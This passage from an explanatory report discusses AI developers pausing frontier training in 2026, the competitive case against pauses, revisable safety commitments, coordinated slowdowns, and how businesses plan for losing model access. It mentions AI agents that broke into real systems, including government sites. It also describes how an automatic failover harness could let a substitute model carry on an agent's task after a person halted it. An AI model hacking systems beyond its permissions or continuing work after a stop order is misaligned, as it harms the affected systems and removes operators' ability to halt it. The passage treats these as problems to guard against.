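Opponents of such requirements argue that they let rivals take the lead. In September President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The best open-weight models are Chinese, and if they are 3 to 12 months behind American models, a two-week pause would use up between 4% and 15% of the lead. One such loss is tolerable, but OpenAI expects to pause again, and a developer's lead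 over its American competitors may be only a few weeks.

In February 2026, Anthropic used the competitive argument to justify dropping its unilateral commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. It reasoned that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. In the delay model, this corresponds to a rival whose risk is above 3.5%. The argument is valid, but it depends on how many customers would leave and how much more dangerous the alternative would be, and Anthropic can't easily establish either. A company also has an obvious interest in high estimates of both.

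In November the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster. The organisers cited the February decision as part of their case. One good argument for a binding commitment is that it settles whether to pause before anyone knows what the company would lose by pausing. Managers who decide case by case have to give up a specific model while investors are watching them.

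The events of the summer gave both sides some evidence. In August Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, adds that the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. So a company can pause without having promised to, and while a rival is still working. But Anthropic paused after its agents had broken into real systems, and a commitment tied to capabilities could have required an earlier pause.

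OpenAI had committed in writing, in its Preparedness Framework, to pause development once a model reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, so that it could work out further protections. When Astra seemed to reach that threshold, the company slowed down and also began revising the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* describes. A commitment is weaker than it looks if the company can rewrite it when it applies, though this one did at least force a decision.

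Developers would lose much less ground to competitors if several of them agreed to slow down together. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions. Companies can't simply arrange this among themselves, because a pact between competitors to slow down may look like an illegal agreement to restrict supply. TechSpot reports that their leaders' calls for a slowdown had already helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit. Companies would also need a way to verify that others were complying, since a developer that suspects its rivals of training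 in secret has little reason to stop.

### When a business depends on a model that may stop

OpenAI's pauses stopped research but did not affect customers. The June directive instead cut off Anthropic's customers for 18 days. A business that relies on one model needs a plan for losing access to it, whether the developer, a court or the government orders the cutoff.

The plan starts with a list of every task that depends on the model, including those that suppliers perform with it. For each task, the business chooses a substitute, such as an older model, one from another company, or people working by hand. It has to test the substitute in advance, since instructions and tools that suit one model often fail with another. It also needs its own copy of each agent's record, kept outside the developer's service, so it can see which payments went out before the stop.

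Suppose a company loses $50,000 for every day without its agents and expects an 18-day stop with a probability of 5% a year. Its expected loss is 0.05 × $900,000 = $45,000 a year. A standby model that takes over after a day and does 80% of the work would reduce the loss from a stop to $220,000, and the expected loss to $11,000 a year. If the standby costs $20,000 a year, it is worth having, because it saves $34,000. But if there is an even chance that the same event also stops the standby, the saving falls to $17,000 and the standby no longer pays for itself. Both might stop because an order covers every model of similar ability, or because they run in the same data centre. An older model is a useful standby because a stop aimed at the newest models may well leave it running, as the June directive did.

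An open-weight model on the company's own machines is the most dependable standby, though an outside overseer cannot control it. Continuity planning can also undermine oversight more simply, because many harnesses can switch automatically to a second model when the first stops responding. If the engineer at the online shop halts her agent and the harness treats the halt as an outage, another model will pick up the record and keep sending the doubled refunds. The harness therefore has to distinguish a failure from an order to stop, and after an order to stop, only a person should be able to start the substitute. With that rule in place, a tested standby makes a stop less disruptive, and an overseer who knows that customers can manage without the agent has less reason to hesitate.
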